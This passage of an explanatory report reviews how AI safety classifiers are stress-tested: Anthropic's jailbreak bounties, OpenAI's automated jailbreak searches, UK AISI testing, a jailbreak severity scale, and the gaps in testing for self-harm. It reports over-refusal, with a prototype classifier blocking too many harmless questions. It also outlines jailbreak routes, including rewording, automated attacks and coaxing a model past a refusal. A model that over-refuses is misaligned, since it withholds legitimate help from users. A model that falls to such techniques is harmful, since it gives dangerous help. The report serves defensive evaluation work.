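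California's annual report will include the number of referral notices a company issued and a description of its protocols, but no personal information. The count will be hard to interpret because a high number could mean that many users are in distress, that the classifier is sensitive or that the company shows the notice to people who don't need it. The report won't show how many users called the helpline or what happened to them.

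Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws with crisis-protocol requirements in 2026, but both take effect only on January 1, 2027.

### Does escalation reduce harm?

No chatbot company appears to have published evidence that alerting people reduces suicide or self-harm. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many alerts it has sent, what share were false alarms or how often its reviewers meet the one-hour target. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include these figures.

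Even complete figures of this kind wouldn't show whether the alerts help. People who receive help after an alert were already at high risk, so they may do worse than other users even if the alert protected them. Withholding alerts at random from people in danger would allow a fairer comparison, but it would be unethical.

OpenAI could instead randomise the invitation, showing a prominent offer of Trusted Contact to half of a large group of consenting adults who had shown some signs of risk. The other half could still find the feature in settings, and everyone would keep the usual helplines and support. Researchers would compare how many people in each half needed hospital treatment for self-harm, using medical records that participants had agreed to share.

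The trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of participants would normally need such treatment within six months, the offer raises enrolment from 5% to 30%, and enrolling lowers a person's risk by a fifth. The two halves would differ by 0.25 percentage points (4.95% against 4.70%). Detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability would take about 115,000 people in each half. Few organisations could recruit that many, but OpenAI might be able to. Deaths would be too rare to compare reliably, so the researchers would have to compare how many people needed hospital treatment. They should also ask participants about unwanted police visits, damaged relationships and whether they had stopped confiding in the chatbot.

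## How classifiers hold up against determined users

A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful texts in a fixed benchmark can still fail against one persistent user. That user can keep rewording a blocked question and post any version that works for others to copy. Companies test how long a classifier withstands such users by paying outsiders to attack it, giving specialists privileged access or running automated attacks. Nearly all the published results concern weapons and cyberattacks.

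In 2025, Ian McKenzie and colleagues showed that testing classifiers against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. They used one classifier to check a chatbot's inputs and another to check its outputs, then tried to get help with catastrophic misuse. The existing attacks they tried produced no harmful answers, but an attack designed for that arrangement succeeded on 71% of the requests.

### How a bounty measures robustness

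Red-teaming means making authorised attempts to break a system in order to find its weaknesses. Anthropic does some of it through bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the procedure:

1. Participants get access to a model guarded by classifiers, along with eight questions about CBRN weapons that it should not answer in detail.
2. They look for one method that gets answers to all eight.
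3. Language models grade the answers. For each question, they have already turned an unprotected model's answer into a rubric, a checklist of important facts. An answer passes if it scores at least half as many points as the unprotected model's. If the unprotected model scored 16, the attacker needs 8.
4. The payment rises with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

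The researchers call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions. They compare systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, because some campaigns were much larger than others. They leave out participants who rarely triggered the classifier, since they may have joined for free access to Claude.

A pass mark of half the expected detail is an imperfect measure of danger. A novice may be unable to use instructions that are missing half the facts, while an expert may need only one of the facts provided. The rubric also gives credit for expected facts without testing whether the instructions would work.

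Participants made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly 114 an hour. Many must have been quick variations or scripted, so the system's failure rate per attempt is a poor guide to the chance that a serious attacker eventually succeeds.

### The 2025 tests

For its first large bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, tested on ten questions. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is therefore the cautious, low end of that range.

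No participant got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's. The most successful participant got six answers about as detailed as that model's.

One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens (about 100 words). A company therefore has to test the whole product, because an accurate classifier is little use if the software keeps sending text after a flag.

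The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical for everyday use. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four of them succeeded on all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was nearly universal, and the other two needed several different jailbreaks.

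The two tests took a similar amount of effort, so the second system's lower refusal rate may help explain why participants found a universal jailbreak for it. But the participants and questions also differed, and one universal jailbreak is too little evidence to be sure.

### The 2026 counts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports bounties on four later systems. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

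| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
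| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The newest system had the lowest rate, but that rate rests on a single failure. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, shows how little one failure can establish. If μ is the average number of failures the system would produce over many campaigns of this size, the limits of the 95% interval come from two equations:

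lower limit: 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.025

upper limit: e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57

Dividing both bounds by 198 gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 failures per thousand attempts. This range includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019, so the data are consistent with no improvement. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the 14 failures fell at random across their combined 893,000 attempts, the newest system would have one failure or none about 15% of the time.

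Anthropic would need much larger tests to show a big improvement. It would need about 1.6 million attempts without a serious failure to establish with 95% confidence that the newest system's failure rate was below a tenth of the oldest system's.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because attempts aren't independent. One participant may use thousands of attempts to refine the same idea and then report several related jailbreaks.

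Anthropic also changed the bounty conditions for the last two systems by raising the maximum reward, replacing four of the questions and giving participants practice questions with their rubrics. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than their rates suggest. But a different model behind the classifiers could also have affected the results, although the researchers think the classifiers matter most. The ranking is suggestive, but the falling rates are weaker evidence of steady improvement than they appear.

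Discovery times are hard to compare for the same reason. Four jailbreaks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half detail, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. The newest system's only serious failure took 30 hours to find, which is less than a full working week for one person but longer than the first failure of any other system took.

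The researchers say that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the newest system, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. The single serious failure must have involved a jailbreak that worked on six or seven questions, so it meets that second definition.

#### What the bounties missed

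Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak of the cascade that produced answers to every question at the required level of detail, but participants could find only what they thought of and had time to try. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Automated attacks have since become a larger concern. In February 2026, Xander Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described what they called the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack triggers many flags while it searches for a jailbreak, so a company that looks for patterns across an account's requests has a good chance of noticing it, even if the finished jailbreak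 gets past the classifier.

#### Whether a jailbreak makes the model less useful

Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on the GPQA Diamond science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, but only 32.3% and 49% under two different jailbreaks. Guessing among the four options would be expected to get 25%, which is not much worse than the lower score, so someone relying on that jailbreak for chemistry would get many wrong answers.

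This loss protects against novices, who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that a better one might preserve even more of the model's ability, and OpenAI has since found jailbreaks with almost no loss in its tests of cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before releasing it in July 2026. The figure is in hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, so one A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work.

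OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks at first, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

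The 0% applies only to that one attack, which OpenAI had studied and built defences against. It doesn't measure how the safeguards would perform against a new attack.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated known attacks, tried systematic variations and searched for new ones. The known cybersecurity jailbreaks and their variations no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. But the search found new jailbreaks that did get help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added defences against those too. OpenAI says one part of this work took 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing power used by the attacking models. Because of that exclusion, the figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

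The underlying model has also become harder to jailbreak. With no classifiers running, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of jailbreak prompts for severe biology requests, and Astra refused 98.2%. Sol's score exaggerates its weakness, because OpenAI had other models write the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, which makes Astra's score more convincing.

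Even at 98.2%, someone who keeps trying may get through. If each attack had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 would work is 1 − 0.982^50, or about 60%. OpenAI therefore also tests its models against attackers that adapt over several messages, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

### Tests by outsiders

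UK AISI has had much better access than an ordinary attacker. When it tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also switch off individual safeguards and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though finding them was taking longer. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

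Cybersecurity safeguards have done worse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, and some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but UK AISI still expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

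These testers could see how the monitor classified each attempt and could read its exact policy, so an outsider would probably need longer. But a criminal group has no launch deadline and can keep trying for months.

OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations for each of the two releases. They spent more than a month on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. For Astra, OpenAI reports that the four organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to get around OpenAI's policy without reducing the model's ability, so one that produced prohibited but poor answers might not have counted. The Astra card's section on jailbreak testing reports no round by UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 every time. Astra may well be much more robust, but the published tests don't include the best comparison, which would be UK AISI's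 results on both models.

#### Biology requests without a jailbreak

SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests and answers harmless ones. It doesn't include a search for jailbreaks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk requests.

| Model with its safeguards | High-risk requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
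|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra refused more of the dangerous requests, but it also failed to answer nearly five times as many harmless ones, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more biology requests in general. Astra still didn't refuse about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should, and a determined user needs no jailbreak for those. Some of the answers may have been of little use, since SecureBio notes that non-refusals vary a lot in risk.

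Outside tests can also catch a problem before a model's public release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Its assessment showed that the early variant was missing refusals, which SecureBio found only because it could test the model with the biology classifiers switched off. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

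A jailbreak can have serious consequences even when people disagree about how dangerous it is. Three days after Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, because of the bypass Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

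Anthropic called the results in Amazon's report routine defensive work, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The weaker models' success is good evidence about those particular results but weaker evidence about the method, which might have produced something more dangerous if used on a harder target.

The retrained classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure, like OpenAI's 0%, covers one known attack. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the suspension followed a breach of safeguards that government testers rated highly.

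A separate dispute that month concerned what counts as a jailbreak. An AI researcher claimed in a post to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers. This is a fair distinction for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where such classifiers are running, but it offers no reassurance about harms that have no strong classifier behind the refusals.

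#### A proposed severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, on which it was working with partners including Amazon. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors add up scores for four factors:

| Factor | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
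| Breadth | The same technique works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops at CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's account of it, the Amazon report would probably be rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it.

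The rating depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when the flaw was new, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure added danger, and it gives companies and governments a more precise question to debate than whether a model has been "jailbroken". But it requires assessors to know what rival models can do, and a broad technique could score zero if the person reporting it had tried only easy targets. The power to raise a rating would be very important in such cases, but the draft leaves its use to judgement.

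### What carries over to self-harm, hate speech and sexual content

The severity scale would work badly for self-harm. Information about suicide methods is available elsewhere, so a reply containing it might score zero for capability gain and still contribute to a death. The bounty's pass mark would also work badly. An attack that gets answers to five of eight questions doesn't count as a serious failure, but one harmful reply to a person in crisis can be enough to cause serious harm.

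A model's loss of ability under a jailbreak does little to limit the harm from hate speech or sexual content. Errors may make a weapons recipe fail, but a racist insult or a sexual story about a child does damage without being accurate.

A determined user may be a person at risk who rephrases the same request out of desperation and doesn't think of themselves as an attacker. In 2025, Annika Marie Schoene and Cansu Canca reported getting detailed self-harm information from several widely used chatbots despite their safeguards. They tested whole products, so their results don't distinguish classifier failures from model failures.

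Even a low failure rate is serious when many people are involved. Suppose 1% of the roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week each try ten times to get dangerous information from it. If one attempt in 1,000 got past every safeguard, ChatGPT would give 150 dangerous replies a week. Very few people try to build a chemical weapon, so the same failure rate would produce far fewer dangerous replies about chemical weapons.

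Published adversarial testing is much less extensive for self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts for Astra covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 do include adversarial examples about self-harm and sexual content, and its simulated users in distress push back against the chatbot's replies. But no company appears to have published the equivalent of Anthropic's bounty counts for a classifier covering any of these three harms.

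A successful attack is harder to define for hate speech than for chemistry. Graders can check a chemistry answer against a list of facts, but they have no such list for hate speech. If an attacker gets a chatbot to write an ambiguous joke about an ethnic group, the joke may violate the policy or it may be allowed. Testers would first have to agree on what the policy prohibits, and reviewers often disagree.

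In 2018, Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues found that small changes that left a text's meaning clear to human readers could defeat every hate-speech classifier they tested. Modern guard models use far more context and should be harder to fool. But many are free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy indefinitely without risking a ban, then try the result on a product that uses the same model.

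The law also makes it harder to test for child sexual abuse material, because a tester who produces an illegal image may have committed a crime. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such images.

Some lessons from the weapons tests should still apply. A self-harm classifier needs tests against people who adapt, a check that text stops after a flag, and new attacks whenever the company changes the chatbot or the filter. A company could also offer a bounty for getting past the self-harm classifier, have clinicians grade the replies, and count every harmful one as a failure. The rates from Anthropic's bounties shouldn't be applied to self-harm, because they describe different classifiers, attackers and definitions of success.

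### Models that run without a filter

All of this testing concerns models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a filter. They can also undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests.

How much a classifier on a hosted model protects against misuse therefore depends partly on how far that model is ahead of the open ones. One of the models that matched Fable 5's findings in the Amazon case was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which releases its Kimi K2 models for download. Blocking Fable from finding those flaws would have done little to stop an attacker with the hardware to run Kimi. Blocking would matter much more for a flaw that only Fable could find, until an open model caught up.

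Open models have been able to generate hate speech and sexual content for years, so a filter on ChatGPT can't prevent a determined propagandist from mass-producing racist posts with another model. The filter can still keep the product from insulting its users, showing sexual content to children or making abuse effortless for people who wouldn't bother to set up their own model.

Self-harm is different again because the person in danger is usually already talking to a particular chatbot. They could switch to an unfiltered model, but many won't, and a safe reply from the chatbot they are using may be what keeps them safe. The existence of open models is therefore a weak argument against filtering self-harm content.

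Developers of open models need safeguards that are harder to remove than a separate classifier. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the data they used to train models. The models still lacked this knowledge after substantial further training on the subject, and the filtering caused little loss of general ability. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering does little against an attacker who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.
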